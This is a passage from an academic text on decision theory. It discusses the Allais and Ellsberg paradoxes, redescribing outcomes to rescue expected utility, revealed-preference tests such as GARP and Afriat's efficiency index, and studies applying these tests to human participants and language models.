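and subtracting $0.89\,u(100)$ from both sides gives

$$0.11\,u(100) > 0.10\,u(500) + 0.01\,u(0).$$

If she picks $q_2$ over $p_2$, then

$$0.10\,u(500) + 0.90\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(100) + 0.89\,u(0),$$

and subtracting $0.89\,u(0)$ gives

$$0.10\,u(500) + 0.01\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(100).$$

These two results contradict each other, whatever numbers we put in for the utilities.

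The assumption at fault is the *independence axiom*, under which someone who prefers one lottery to another still prefers it after we mix both, in the same proportion, with a third. Let $l$ be a lottery that pays 500 with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. Then $p_1$ is an 11% chance of 100 mixed with an 89% chance of 100, while $q_1$ is an 11% chance of $l$ mixed with the same 89% chance. The options $p_2$ and $q_2$ are the same as $p_1$ and $q_1$, except that the 89% chance is of nothing. By independence, the part that two options share can't affect the choice between them. So picking $p_1$ over $q_1$ implies that she prefers 100 to $l$, and picking $q_2$ over $p_2$ implies the opposite.

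Robinson and Wang note that roughly half the participants violated independence in each of two studies that motivated a well-known 1992 rival to expected utility theory.

A defender can reply that the two zeros on ball 11 are different outcomes. Someone who picked $q_1$ and draws ball 11 has thrown away a certain 100 million, and she will kick herself. Someone who picked $q_2$ never expected much and will regret it less. So we write "zero with regret" in the column for $q_1$ and leave plain zero in the column for $q_2$. If $R$ stands for zero with regret, both of her choices maximize expected utility as long as

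$$0.10\,u(500) + 0.01\,u(R) < 0.11\,u(100) < 0.10\,u(500) + 0.01\,u(0).$$

For example, let the utilities be 0 for nothing, 10 for 100 million, 12 for 500 million and −20 for zero with regret. Then $p_1$ is worth 10 and $q_1$ is worth 9.9, while $p_2$ is worth 1.1 and $q_2$ is worth 1.2.

Redescribing the outcome preserves the claim that she maximizes expected utility, but it gives up the prediction that connected the two choices. Under the original description, anyone who saw her pick $p_1$ could predict that she would pick $p_2$. Now she may pick either. If the defender adds that regret is unpleasant, so that $u(R)$ is below $u(0)$, she still can't pick $q_1$ together with $p_2$, because that would require zero with regret to be better than plain zero. Even with this addition, the theory rules out only one of the four possible patterns, where the original ruled out two, and hardly anyone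 would have expected that one pattern anyway.

The redescription is also selective. If she picks $p_1$ and ball 4 comes up, she has just missed 500 million, and presumably she regrets that too. Baccelli and Mongin point out that a consistent account would have to include regret in that outcome as well, and that her choice would then depend on how the regrets balance.

### Rules for telling outcomes apart

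The decision theorist Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that when outcomes are redescribed to fit people's choices, "no longer is zero the same as zero". In 1975 the psychologist Amos Tversky warned that, without constraints, one can always interpret the consequences so that the axioms hold. He said the theory is then empty, both as a description of choice and as a guide to it.

Two characters in Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, show how hard it is to find the right constraint. Maurice, whom Filipović borrows from the philosopher John Broome, would rather stay home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay home, because staying home would then be cowardly. His preferences run in a circle, and we can straighten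 them out by splitting "home" in two:

$$\text{home, not cowardly} \succ \text{Rome} \succ \text{mountaineering} \succ \text{home, cowardly}.$$

Herb buys shares and cares only about the return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. If we split Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", we get a ranking of the same shape as Maurice's. Most people want to excuse Maurice but not Herb. However, we can turn any circular preference into a ranking by splitting outcomes this way.

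Broome's rule is that we should treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He thinks cowardice makes staying home worse, so Maurice may count staying home out of cowardice as a separate outcome. Filipović tests the rule on a variation of the case, in which Maurice would spend his evening at home watching a documentary about mountains and would feel silly if he had just turned down a trip to real ones. Whether he may rationally treat staying home and feeling silly as a different outcome depends on whether feeling silly changes the value of staying home. But we can't say whether it does until we have decided whether Maurice may rationally distinguish the two outcomes, which is what we wanted the rule to settle.

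Whether the rule is circular depends on what Broome means by "rational". Baccelli and Mongin distinguish a thin sense, on which someone's preferences only have to be consistent with one another, from a thick sense, on which they also need a good justification. The rule is circular in the thin sense, because we can't check preferences for consistency before we know what the outcomes are. It isn't circular in the thick sense, but we then need a theory of what people have reason to want. Broome would accept the need for such a theory, since he thinks rationality can't consist of consistency alone.

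The thick version is unsuitable, though, for testing how people actually choose. Suppose a superstitious man never takes the slice nearest the window. There may be no good reason to care where a slice was on the plate, so by Broome's rule its position is not part of the outcome. We would then record his choices as inconsistent, although he wants something definite and always acts to get it.

James Dreier objects from the other direction. An observer can often think up a reason that would make someone's choices consistent, but it might not be the person's own reason. On the rule that Lara Buchak extracts from his work, outcomes are different if and only if the agent actually prefers one to the other. Dreier would find out by asking the agent, sometimes about choices that nobody could really face. For example, Maurice has to compare mountaineering with staying home when Rome is the only alternative.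 He can't face this as a real choice, because mountaineering would then be an alternative too. But if the ranking above is really his, he should prefer staying home. If he doesn't, or if he had never noticed the circle and doesn't care about cowardice, his preferences are inconsistent.

Dreier's rule avoids circularity only if the answers to his questions provide evidence beyond the disputed choices. An observer who infers from those same choices that Maurice must distinguish two kinds of staying home is still reasoning in a circle. The rule is weak even when the answers are honest because, as Filipović points out, Herb could give all the right ones. He may sincerely prefer "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen.

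Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, adds a case in which the test gives the opposite kind of wrong result. Mauricette has the same circular preferences as Maurice, but for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she likes Rome even more. But she prefers home to Rome, because going to Italy when she could have stayed home makes her homesick. If asked Dreier's question about home and mountaineering, she will probably choose the mountains and so fail the test, although her reasons seem as good as Maurice's. We could fix this by splitting "Rome" instead of "home", but then the questioner has to know which outcome to split before asking. Mamou considers having her answer every such question, but objects that this demands far too much of her.

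It is also doubtful that asking would work for Allais's lotteries. Baccelli and Mongin think someone might well say she would have regretted $q_1$ without meaning that there are two kinds of zero. Her regret could have influenced the choice in some other way.

Philip Pettit proposes that two outcomes are different when they differ in properties that the agent desires or dislikes. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this is a separate rule, because the properties that someone desires are her reasons for preferring one outcome to another. The proposal is open to the same circularity if we infer the desire from the choice we want it to explain. But it helps with testing, because the same property can occur in different situations. If Maurice dislikes being a coward, that should affect what he does both at the swimming pool and at the dentist's.

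Herb could claim to dislike the property of being a Fiat offered next to a Volkswagen, which applies to no other choice. One might ban properties that only describe what else is on offer, but Filipović replies that Herb can then say Italian cars do badly beside German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. Filipović concludes that any rule that defers to the agent's own interests allows too much. That may be right if the question is whether Herb is rational. But for predicting what he does, his silly reason about the war is better than his first reason, because it also applies to every other Italian and German carmaker.

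### Working the redescription out in full

Baccelli and Mongin think that rules of this kind miss the main problem. For them, a remark about politeness or regret only begins an explanation, and the defender must develop it with the formal tools of decision theory, then check whether the axiom still holds and whether the puzzling choices follow from the explanation. They ask about the axioms as norms of rationality, but the requirement suits a descriptive theory at least as well. They apply this requirement to three cases.

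Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura have a theory of choice under norms, in which each menu comes with a list of forbidden options. For the guest choosing cake, the list contains the largest slice, and the contraction condition then covers only the permitted slices. Politeness forbids her the medium slice when it is the larger of two, so the revised condition doesn't apply, and she again satisfies it only vacuously. Baccelli and Mongin count this against the redescription. That seems a little harsh, because the theory is vacuous only about the two plates in Sen's example. When the plate holds the medium and the large slice, the norm permits only the medium one, so she has to take it.

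If we take regret seriously, we have to measure it for every ball, and then it can't explain Allais's pattern. An agent's regret is the difference between the best she could have got with the ball drawn and what she did get. A very cautious agent might choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. With the utilities from before, $p_1$ could cause a regret of 2, when one of balls 1–10 comes up, and $q_1$ could cause a regret of 10, when ball 11 comes up, so she picks $p_1$. The regrets in the other pair are exactly the same, because balls 12–100 pay equally well in both options of a pair and cause no regret. She therefore picks $p_2$, contrary to Allais's pattern. Regret measured ball by ball satisfies the *sure-thing principle*, a close relative of independence. Under this principle, changing a result that two options share can't reverse the preference between them. Regret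 measured this way therefore can't explain why anyone would violate the principle.

Disappointment does explain it. A disappointed person compares her result with the other results that her own lottery could have produced. In a model by the decision theorist David Bell, she compares it with the lottery's average payout, which is 139 million for $q_1$, 50 million for $q_2$ and 11 million for $p_2$. Suppose, to keep the sums easy, that any result below the average costs her one unit of utility, and that she maximizes the expected total. Then

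$$p_1 = 10, \qquad q_1 = 0.10(12) + 0.89(10-1) + 0.01(0-1) = 9.2,$$

$$p_2 = 0.11(10) + 0.89(0-1) = 0.21, \qquad q_2 = 0.10(12) + 0.90(0-1) = 0.30.$$

She picks $p_1$ and $q_2$, as Allais said. But the value of a result on one ball now depends on what the other balls would have paid, so her choices among sums of money violate the sure-thing principle. Baccelli and Mongin reach this point by having her compare the worst result of each lottery, including disappointment, but that rule would make her pick $p_2$, where a zero falls only 11 million short of the average. Averaging, as above, avoids the problem. Their conclusion still holds for both feelings. With a worked-out theory, the defender can keep the principle or explain the choices, but not both.

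Their most successful case comes from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains one red ball and two others, each either black or yellow, and the agent isn't told which. She would rather bet 100 dollars on red than on black, and would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If she bets on what she thinks is more likely, the first preference implies that she thinks red is more likely than black. The second implies that she thinks black is more likely than red, since yellow wins in both of the bets being compared.

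The repair here leaves the outcomes alone and describes her uncertainty more fully. She doesn't know what the urn contains, and she doesn't know which ball will come out. In *second-order expected utility*, she works out the expected utility of a bet for each possible urn, applies a curved function to each result, and then averages over the urns. Let winning be worth 1 and losing 0, let the four possible colourings of the two other balls be equally likely, and let the function be the square root. The bet on red wins with probability 1/3 in every urn, so its value is $\sqrt{1/3} \approx 0.58$. The bet on black wins with probability 2/3 in one urn, 1/3 in two and 0 in the last:

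$$\tfrac14\left(\sqrt{2/3} + 2\sqrt{1/3} + 0\right) \approx 0.49.$$

In the same way, "black or yellow" comes to about 0.82 and "red or yellow" to about 0.80. Both of Ellsberg's preferences follow.

The agent still has an ordinary expected utility within each kind of uncertainty, but not over the two together. So the defender has rescued Ellsberg's agent by changing the theory, which Baccelli and Mongin think a good repair usually has to do. Someone testing the expected-utility claim should count Ellsberg's choices as a failure of that claim and treat the second-order version as a new hypothesis. The new hypothesis predicts, for example, that if we tell the agent what is in the urn, the square root will no longer affect the order of the bets, and she should pick the likelier one.

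### Trusting the modeller, or refusing the detail

Fumagalli (2025), in *Standard rationality versus inclusive rationality*, is more permissive about redescription. The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman had argued that the axioms would be empty if we redescribed the options after every violation. Fumagalli agrees, but replies that some redescriptions are more plausible than others. If someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to cake and cake to an apple, a modeller may include the price, calories or position of the food in the description only if that feature affects her preferences or could plausibly affect them. Fumagalli thinks demanding a general rule would be unreasonable, because the right description depends on the purpose of the model and the abilities of the agent.

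Fumagalli is right that modellers often manage without a rule. They don't need one to dismiss the day of the week as the reason a guest took the small slice. But "could plausibly affect" lets in a great deal, including "zero with regret", which is very plausible and still left the theory without its prediction. "Does affect" is a better standard, provided that the evidence comes from something other than the choice in dispute. If the only evidence that the alternatives matter to the guest is that her preferences are cyclic, Fumagalli's reply does not answer the charge of unfalsifiability.

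Filipović would reject the finer descriptions. On this proposal, an outcome is something that a person can choose, exchange and end up with regardless of what else was on offer. Staying home is therefore the same outcome whether Maurice turned down Rome or the mountains. How he got something can still matter, so a stolen 100 dollars may differ from a gift of 100 dollars. Maurice's preferences are then circular, but Filipović accepts that they are rational. The drawback is that rationality no longer always requires transitivity.

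Coarse outcomes also have a practical use, because they are what people trade. A trader could charge Maurice a small fee each time to swap mountaineering for Rome, Rome for staying home, and home for mountaineering. He would be back where he started with less money. Counting "home" as two different outcomes doesn't protect him from this. Broome thinks the trick is unfair, since offering Maurice the mountains makes staying home worse for him, as if the trader had stolen his shirt and sold it back. This dispute may not matter much outside philosophy, since Filipović cites a review of more than 100 studies of people who broke the axioms, which found no evidence that anyone had exploited them in this way.

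Coarse descriptions of outcomes make refutation too easy. A single polite guest would refute the stable-ranking claim, and we would learn only that she cares about something besides cake. Schwarz, in *Objects of revealed preference*, makes a similar complaint about economists who assume that people value only bundles of goods. If you take an apple so that someone else can have the banana, these economists will record that you prefer apples.

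But Schwarz doesn't think we can simply add all the missing detail. Perhaps you wanted the thing on the left, or wanted an apple on a Monday afternoon in Paris when the alternative was a banana. If the description includes everything you might care about, no option ever occurs twice, and we can't use one choice to predict another. He knows of no good solution. Perhaps nobody can infer a person's values from her choices without first assuming something about those values. A test can still start from a guess about them, as long as the guess could turn out to be wrong.

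### A procedure for testing

Researchers have to guess what counts as an outcome before they look at the choices. Robinson and Wang argue that people who propose a theory should state its intended scope from the start, and the same goes for what the theory counts as an outcome.

1. Before looking at the choices, list the features that make two outcomes different, and treat outcomes that agree on all of them as the same. The list can draw on interviews or on what the agent did elsewhere.
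2. Work out which patterns of choice the list rules out. If it rules out none, it is too detailed and needs to be shorter.
3. If the agent makes a forbidden choice, record a failure for the theory with that list. Anyone may then propose a new feature, but they have to say whether the agent likes or dislikes it and enter it wherever it occurs.
4. Use the new feature to predict a choice in a different setting, where the old list gives a different prediction or none. Add it to the list only if the prediction succeeds.

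Suppose our list of outcomes for the guest included only the sizes of the slices. Her two choices then count as a failure, and somebody proposes that she dislikes taking the largest slice from another person. We can test this by offering her the same plate when nobody else will be eating. If politeness is the reason, she should stop avoiding the largest slice. If she still takes the second-largest, she may just have a habit, or want a modest amount of cake without looking greedy to herself, and "largest slice taken from another person" stays off the list.

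We can also tell Maurice and Herb apart without judging whether their preferences are rational. If Maurice dislikes being a coward, he should be happy to stay home when bad weather has closed the mountains. "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" implies nothing about any other choice, so we exclude it as an outcome and count Herb's circular preferences as a failure. If Herb explains them by the war, we can test that explanation by offering him shares in other Italian and German companies.

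When a single ball drawn from an urn decides both of Allais's lotteries, regret that compares their outcomes ball by ball can't produce his pattern of choices. But Baccelli and Mongin mention a theory of regret by the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden that does produce it, assuming that each lottery has its own draw. So if this kind of regret explains the pattern, people should show the pattern when the draws are separate but not when a single ball decides both lotteries. Disappointment, which involves only the lottery a person chose, should produce the pattern either way.

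The procedure will sometimes reject a true explanation. Someone might care about a thing in only one situation, and then no other situation would reveal it. We would record a failure even though she had chosen for the sake of an outcome. A tester has to tolerate some of these mistakes, because a procedure that accepted every such explanation would also have to accept Herb's.

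## Testing whether choices fit one stable ranking

Economists usually test the stable-ranking claim by looking at how people spend a budget. The menu is every combination of goods that a person can afford, and two outcomes count as different only if they give her different amounts of some good. Someone who buys one combination turns down all the others within her budget, so a few purchases can rule out many rankings.

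### Apples and pears

Suppose a shopper spends 10 euros a week on fruit. In the first week apples cost 1 euro a kilo and pears cost 2, and she buys 2 kilos of apples and 4 of pears, or (2, 4) for short. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys (4, 2).

| | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Week 1, prices (1, 2)** | 10, bought | 8 |
| **Week 2, prices (2, 1)** | 8 | 10, bought |

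If she always prefers more fruit to less, no single ranking fits both of her choices. In the first week she bought (2, 4) when she could have had (6, 2) for her 10 euros, so she ranks (2, 4) at least as high as (6, 2), and therefore above (4, 2). In the second week she bought (4, 2) when she could have had (2, 6), so by the same reasoning she ranks (4, 2) above (2, 4).

Economists say that a purchase *reveals* a preference for the bundle bought over every bundle that cost no more at the time, and a strict preference over every bundle that cost less. If she buys $x^t$ at prices $p^t$, we write

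$$x^t \mathrel{R} y \ \text{ if } \ p^t\cdot x^t \ge p^t\cdot y, \qquad x^t \mathrel{P} y \ \text{ if } \ p^t\cdot x^t > p^t\cdot y.$$

The *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, forbids cycles. If a chain of revealed preferences leads from one purchase to another, the second purchase must not reveal a strict preference for itself over the first:

$$\text{if } x^1 \mathrel{R} x^2 \mathrel{R} \cdots \mathrel{R} x^K, \text{ then not } x^K \mathrel{P} x^1.$$

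The shopper's cycle has only two links. With three or more goods, a cycle can involve many purchases even if no two of them directly contradict each other.

Like the contraction condition, GARP only forbids combinations of choices, so nobody can violate it with a single purchase. Testing it also requires auxiliary assumptions. If the shopper still had pears left over from the first week, she had more to eat in the second week than she bought, and the contradiction may disappear.

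### What passing the test proves

The test needs the assumption that she prefers more fruit to less. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a utility function that gives every bundle the same number fits any purchases, because every affordable bundle is then as good as any other. Without some assumption of this kind, the claim that she maximizes utility rules out no purchases.

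With it, the economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is the only restriction. For any finite list of purchases, GARP holds if and only if some continuous and strictly increasing utility function makes each purchase the best that the shopper could afford. The proof shows how to build the function. Suppose she had bought (6, 2) in the first week and (2, 6) in the second. Each bundle would have cost 14 in the week when she bought the other, so GARP holds. Now let

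$$U(a,b) = \min(a+2b,\ 2a+b),$$

where $a$ is kilos of apples and $b$ is kilos of pears. The first term is what the bundle costs at the first week's prices, and the second is what it costs at the second week's. In the first week she can't afford any bundle for which $a+2b$ is above 10, so no affordable bundle has a utility above 10. Her purchase, (6, 2), has a utility of exactly 10. The same goes for (2, 6) in the second week. With more purchases there are more terms, and GARP guarantees that we can adjust them so that the method still works.

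This method can fail to find a utility function, unlike the rule that assigns utility 1 to whatever the agent does. For example, no increasing function of apples and pears fits the original purchases, (2, 4) and (4, 2).

The theory also makes a prediction about a third week. Suppose apples and pears both cost 1 euro a kilo, and the shopper who bought (6, 2) and (2, 6) now spends 8 euros. GARP implies that she will buy at least 2 kilos of each. Buying 7 kilos of apples and 1 of pears, for example, would violate GARP, because she could have had (6, 2) for the same 8 euros, and in the first week she chose (6, 2) even though (7, 1) was cheaper. Under the function above, she would buy 4 kilos of each, but other functions fit the first two weeks equally well and predict a different purchase. Passing the test therefore proves that some ranking fits her choices, but usually doesn't show which one.

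### Scoring a failure

With enough purchases, hardly anyone satisfies GARP exactly, so researchers measure how badly people fail. The usual measure is Afriat's *efficiency index*, often called the critical cost efficiency index or CCEI. To calculate it, we work out what each purchase reveals as if the shopper had only a fraction $e$ of her money. The index is the largest $e$ at which no contradictions remain.

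In the original example, (2, 4) counts as strictly preferred to (4, 2) only if

$$10e > 8,$$

and the same inequality decides whether (4, 2) counts as strictly preferred to (2, 4). If $e$ is above 0.8, both hold and GARP fails. At 0.8 neither does. So her index is 0.8, and economists would say that her choices are consistent with wasting up to 20% of her budget.

The index can slightly overstate how well choices fit a ranking. Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, give an example in which someone buys (4, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 5) at prices (1, 2), spending 12 each time. The other bundle would have cost 9 when she bought (4, 4) and exactly 12 when she bought (2, 5). This violates GARP, but an arbitrarily small cut in her budget removes the violation, so her index is 1. They prove that any index that avoids this problem, by giving a perfect score only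 to choices that satisfy GARP, will sometimes jump when the data barely change. In practice, a score of 1 means that the choices either fit a ranking or come very close to fitting one.

### Catching a random shopper

A shopper might also pass because the test was too easy. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker described consumers who choose at random from their budget lines. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, used such consumers to measure the power of a revealed-preference test, which is the probability that a random chooser violates GARP.

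We can work this out for the two weeks of fruit. In the first week a random shopper buys between 0 and 10 kilos of apples, with every amount equally likely, and spends the rest on pears. Her bundle is $(a, (10-a)/2)$. In the second week it would cost

$$2a + \frac{10-a}{2} = 5 + 1.5a,$$

which is less than 10 only if $a$ is below $10/3$. This happens a third of the time. By symmetry, her second bundle would have cost less than 10 in the first week a third of the time too. She violates GARP only if both happen, and the probability of that is

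$$\frac13 \times \frac13 = \frac19.$$

If we watch somebody for these two weeks and she passes, we learn very little, because eight out of nine shoppers choosing at random would also pass.

The test's power depends a lot on the budgets. Two choices can violate GARP only if the budget lines cross. If prices stay the same and she has more money in the second week, the second line lies entirely outside the first, so no violation is possible. Power also depends on how much the prices change. The next table keeps the 10 euros and the swap of prices, but varies how much the more expensive fruit costs.

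| Price of the dearer fruit, if the other costs 1 | Random shoppers who violate GARP | Lowest possible index | Random shoppers with an index below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 23% | 0.91 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 0.67 | 8% |
| 2 | 11% | 0.50 | 7% |
| 4 | 4% | 0.25 | 3% |

When prices hardly change, violations are common but waste little money. A researcher who accepts any score above 0.9 would then accept everyone. When prices change a lot, violations waste more money, but shoppers who choose at random make fewer of them.

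It is more effective to collect more choices. If the shopper faces each of the original two budgets $n$ times, a random chooser violates GARP with probability

$$\left(1-\left(\tfrac23\right)^n\right)^2,$$

which is about 75% for five times each and 97% for ten. A researcher can do this calculation, or simulate it for more complicated budgets, before anyone has made a choice. If the power turns out to be low, it is better to change the budgets than to run the test.

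Few people choose at random, so high power against random choice is not enough. Someone who mostly follows a ranking and occasionally strays is harder to detect than a random chooser, so Bronars's figure is probably too optimistic for realistic kinds of inconsistency. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, note that there is no obvious alternative to rational choice to measure power against. They assume instead that a small change in prices or income never causes a big jump in what someone buys. This lets them calculate how many randomly drawn budgets are enough to detect a departure of a given size from rational choice. The calculation requires a limit on how sharply purchases can respond, which they admit researchers may find hard to determine.

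### Dutch households and Midwestern groceries

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a budget experiment with 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel. Each participant made 25 choices online. In each round, the computer drew a budget line at random, and the participant divided points between two accounts at the prices it implied. Each account had an equal chance of being the one that paid out, at 25 cents a point. Participants were paid for one round, which the computer picked at the end.

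The average efficiency index was 0.881. In an earlier laboratory experiment, 93 students and staff at Berkeley faced 50 budgets each and averaged 0.954, with 60 of them scoring above 0.95. Fifty budgets make a harder test than 25, so their higher average probably comes from differences in the people or the setting.

In the Dutch sample, older participants scored 5.1 percentage points lower than younger ones, and people with low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than people with high incomes. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, after controls for income and education. This is only a correlation, but it counts somewhat against the explanation that low scorers had consistent preferences about something the experimenters left out, because there is no obvious reason why people with unusual tastes in accounts should be poorer.

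However, people can get a high index by choosing badly in a consistent way. Twenty-nine participants almost always put everything into the same account. Someone who always does this maximizes the points in that account and so scores a perfect 1, even though she often buys the more expensive account when the cheaper one is equally likely to pay out.

To detect this, Choi and colleagues added the mirror image of every choice, swapping the two prices and the two amounts. For example, if a participant buys (2, 4) at prices (1, 2), the mirror image is (4, 2) at prices (2, 1). These two choices are the same as the shopper's two weeks of fruit, which have an index of 0.8. Adding the mirror images lowered the average score from 0.881 to 0.733.

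Adding the mirror images requires an assumption about what counts as an outcome, namely that 4 points in the left account and 2 in the right is the same gamble as 2 in the left and 4 in the right. Without the mirror images, the two may differ. The assumption seems reasonable for accounts that differ only in position, and it makes the theory rule out more. So a large part of what looks like maximization in this experiment depends on letting people care which account holds which amount.

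In *The money pump as a measure of revealed preference violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) studied household food purchases in the American Midwest between 1991 and 1993. They scored violations by the share of a shopper's spending that a trader could extract. For the shopper with the apples and pears, the trader buys each bundle in the week when it costs 8 euros and sells it to her in the week when she pays 10. He makes 4 euros on the 20 that she spends, so her score is 20%. Echenique and colleagues found many violations in the food data, but most were small, and they could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational.

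That result is weaker support for the stable-ranking claim than it may seem. Violations are always small when prices don't change much, as the first row of the table shows, and grocery prices often move only a little from week to week. Failing to reject rationality is also not the same as having evidence for it. In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) propose a test that starts from the hypothesis that the consumer behaves randomly, and counts her as approximately maximizing utility only if the data are good enough to reject that hypothesis.

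### From a ranking to expected utility

Budget experiments with accounts that pay out by chance can also test the expected-utility claim, which is much more demanding than GARP. If each account has an even chance of paying out, someone who buys (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) violates expected utility with that single choice, because she could have bought (5, 2.5) for the same money. Her larger possible payout would then be 5 instead of 4, and her smaller one 2.5 instead of 2, with the same chances. Choosing an option that is worse in this way violates *stochastic dominance*.

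Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, reanalysed the Berkeley data, which contain 50 choices per person. If we tolerate an index as low as 0.9, more than 80% of participants pass GARP, and more than half of those also fit expected utility. Random choices that happened to satisfy GARP had practically no chance of also fitting expected utility, so an easy test does not explain why these participants passed.

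In *Ever since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026), participants chose among three accounts with equal chances. For the vast majority, violations of independence, the axiom at issue in Allais's choices, were small compared with violations of ordering or stochastic dominance. Allais's example is still a counterexample, but this result suggests that when people spread their money over many gambles, expected utility usually fails because they don't follow a stable ranking very exactly or they overlook an option that is plainly better. Theories that relax only independence would not help much with either problem.

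*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026), by the same researchers, studies Ellsberg's problem of unknown probabilities using data on 154 people. One of three accounts paid out with a probability of one third, and the other two shared the remaining two thirds in unknown proportions. Only 20 participants satisfied GARP exactly, and nobody fitted expected utility exactly. With a tolerance of 0.9, 28.6% fitted expected utility with equal probabilities, and 50% fitted at least one of two more permissive theories. The scores for a stable ranking and for expected utility were about the same as under known probabilities, but there was more room for other theories to improve the fit.

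Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, analysed three experiments with more than 1,000 participants each. They found that many people nearly maximized some utility function but were further from maximizing expected utility. They also argue that the efficiency index is the wrong measure of distance from expected utility, because it measures how much budgets must shrink to make choices consistent, while expected utility restricts how people respond to relative prices.

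Suppose two accounts have equal chances, and somebody buys (6, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (7, 1) at prices (2, 3). She satisfies GARP, since (6, 2) was too expensive when she bought (7, 1), and adding the mirror images creates no violation. But she took the more extreme gamble when the first account was relatively more expensive, at two thirds of the second's price instead of half. She couldn't make both choices if an extra point is worth less to her the more points she has, as expected utility theorists usually assume. Her first choice implies that an extra point at 6 is worth half as much as one at 2. An extra point at 7 is worth no more than one at 6, and one at 1 is worth at least as much as one at 2, so the ratio at her second choice can't be as high as two thirds. Her efficiency index is still 1, the maximum, and cutting her budgets wouldn't change the price ratio.

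The two groups may disagree less than it seems. The measure that Echenique and colleagues use also picks up violations of stochastic dominance, which Dembo and colleagues separate from violations of independence. Both results would follow if many people choose by a rough ranking and sometimes buy too much of the expensive account. Someone who fails a test of expected utility may therefore not be violating the independence axiom, and we should check whether she passes GARP and respects dominance before attributing her failure to independence.

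### The same tests on language models

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) also gave budget tasks to a language model, OpenAI's GPT. The tasks covered risk, time, social preferences and food, and GPT scored higher than human participants. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in all four areas, though the tasks used only two goods and fairly few budgets.

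Results on moral questions are much weaker. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) tested 39 models over 161 rounds each. In each round, a model answered five moral questions together, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, by choosing from 100 combinations of answers that followed a constraint like a budget line. Seror compared each model's consistency score with those of simulated choosers that picked at random from the same lists. Seven models scored higher than 95% of the random choosers. About two of the 39 would do so by luck, so some models probably were more consistent than chance, but at the 95% threshold the test could not distinguish the other 32 from random choosers. All seven date from around 2024, and newer models may do better or worse.

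More recent work has found that the scores depend on how researchers ask. *Revealed Rationality* reports a 2025 study in which telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert substantially reduced its consistency with GARP. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with different returns and risks. The models' rankings were almost perfectly transitive, but moving an investment to another place in the list could change how strongly they favoured it. If a model has one ranking when we call it an economist and another when we don't, we can't use a high score under one prompt to predict much about its choices under the other. A test of the stable-ranking claim should therefore mix the prompts within one set of choices, unless the claim covers only one prompt.

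### Passing without consulting a ranking

Imagine a shopper who spends half her fruit money on apples and half on pears every week, because that is how her mother did it. At prices (1, 2) she buys (5, 2.5), and at prices (2, 1) she buys (2.5, 5). She will satisfy GARP on any budgets we give her, since splitting the money evenly is exactly what maximizes

$$U(a,b) = a \times b.$$

But she has never compared two bundles of fruit. Choi and colleagues make the same point about their participants, some of whom may have handled a complicated task by adopting a simple rule. Those participants' choices would be consistent, but the ranking we infer from them might not be their true one. Seror likewise says that his method does not show where a model's consistency comes from, and that it may only reflect imitation of how people talk about morality.

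We have to give the shopper a choice that the rule doesn't cover, because the rule and the ranking agree on all budgets of the same kind. Suppose a neighbour offers her one of two free bags, the first with 5 kilos of apples and 2 of pears, the second with 3 kilos of each. The rule doesn't apply, since it is about splitting money and she isn't spending any. The ranking favours the first bag, by 10 to 9. If she takes the second bag, the ranking failed to predict her choice, even though it described her shopping very well.

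## Testing with changed menus and descriptions

Budget tests change what a person can afford. Another kind of test keeps two options the same but changes their context, for example by adding a third option to the menu or rewording the question. If the woman takes her umbrella rather than her raincoat, but takes the raincoat when a broken umbrella hangs there too, her choice is *context-dependent*.

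If the context changed what she gets, or gave her information about what she would get, one ranking of outcomes can produce both choices, so her choices don't falsify the theory. If it did neither, and we fixed the list of outcomes in advance, her choices falsify the stable-ranking claim. They don't falsify the outcome-guidance claim, because she may have chosen for the sake of the outcome both times but valued it differently each time. Nor do they falsify the bare maximization claim, which is compatible with any choice.

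| What the context does | Example | Claim at risk | Follow-up experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Changes what the agent gets** | Sen's guest, for whom the medium slice is polite on one plate and rude on another | The stable-ranking claim, but only with a list of outcomes that omits politeness | Let her choose when nobody else will eat |
| **Tells the agent something** | A diner who learns from the menu how good the cook is | A fixed ranking of dishes, but not of meals as they turn out | Give him the same news without changing the menu |
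| **Does neither** | A shopper who wants a pen more because a worse pen lies next to it | The stable-ranking claim, and with it the expected-utility claim | Equalize outcomes and information, and see whether the effect remains |

### Snails on the menu

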